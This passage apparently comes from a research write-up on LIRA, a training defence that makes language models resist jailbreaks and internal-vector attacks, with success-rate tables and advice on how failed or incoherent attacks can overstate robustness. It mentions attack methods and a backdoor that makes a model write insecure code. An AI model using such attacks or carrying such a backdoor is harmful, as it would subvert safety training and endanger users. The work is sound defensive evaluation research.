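over the positions of the response, which is KL(clean‖attacked) for an attack the defender controls. A second KL term keeps the trained model's answers to harmless instructions close to the original's. LIRA also blocks the training signals that would let the model patch its wording at the last moment, so it has to change how it represents the instruction.

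An adversarial version alternates this training with a search for new internal representations of a request that still produce a harmful answer. The early layers are trained to create these representations, and the middle layers are trained to neutralise them. The table compares both versions with the original models and two earlier defences, showing the success rates of an automated text attack and an attack that directly alters the vectors representing the request.

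| Model and attack | Original | Gradient difference | Circuit Breakers | LIRA | Adversarial LIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, text | 57.1% | 44.5% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, vectors | 95.3% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vectors | 93.8% | 57.8% | 65.6% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

With LIRA, these models refused less than 1% of harmless requests, and their general knowledge barely changed. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the adversarial version cut the vector attack's success rate from 86.9% to 9.6%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy by 5.9 points.

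To test how much of the table's result comes from using KL, Easley and Farquhar replaced it with cross-entropy on the words of the benign response. They report that KL generalised significantly better to attacks missing from the training data, both for the vector attack and for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. They give no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Cross-entropy and KL have the same optimum when averaged over infinitely many responses sampled from the original model, because cross-entropy then equals KL(original‖trained) plus a constant. In practice, there may be only one response per request. Cross-entropy then rewards the model for raising the probability of one particular word at each position, while matching the original under KL also involves the probabilities of every alternative. Easley and Farquhar suspect that the easiest way for the model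 to match all these probabilities is to treat the disguised request as the plain one, and that this is why the defence carries over to new disguises.

### When failed attacks make a defence look strong

A low success rate can mean that a defence is strong or that the attacks were poor. Before testing LIRA, Easley and Farquhar ran a standard suite of attacks on Gemma 2 2B with only its ordinary safety training. Two gradient-based attacks succeeded about 2% of the time, two paraphrasing attacks about 4%, and the rest almost never. The vector attack succeeded on the same model 86.9% of the time, so the low rates did not mean the model was secure.

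Few outsiders could alter a model's vectors, so that figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate of everyday risk. Still, the gap shows that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model is robust. LIRA's results are limited in a similar way, because Easley and Farquhar left paraphrasing attacks out of the main tests after judging the few successes to be marginal. They also do not report how many of the weak attacks failed because the output was incoherent.

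Incoherent outputs can also make a model look more robust than it is. In the steering sweep by Cao and colleagues, a tester who tried only the highest strength would have recorded no successes in 313 attempts and might have called the model robust. At half that strength, 117 attempts succeeded, so the failures at the highest strength gave no evidence that the model would keep refusing under weaker steering.

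Nonsense can come from the defence as well as from a clumsy attack, since Circuit Breakers produces it by design. Testers can tell which by varying the attack's strength. If the output goes straight from refusal to gibberish, with no harmful answers at any strength, the defence is probably responsible. If harmful answers appear at an intermediate strength, the original attack was too strong, and its success rate made the model look more robust than it is.

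Testers have to record refusals, nonsense and harmful answers separately. Easley and Farquhar gave their judge model a separate category for nonsense, partly because a judge without one might count the nonsensical output of the Circuit Breakers defence as harmful. That error would make a defence look weaker than it is, whereas counting nonsense as refusal can make it look stronger.

A divergence penalty can reduce incoherence in a test, but a badly chosen weight makes the result misleading in another way. At p = 0.0001, an ideal search would succeed 69% of the time with a weight of 0.1 and 1.5% of the time with a weight of 0.2. A penalised search that finds nothing at one weight may therefore have failed because the penalty held it too close to the clean refusal, rather than because the model resists the attack.
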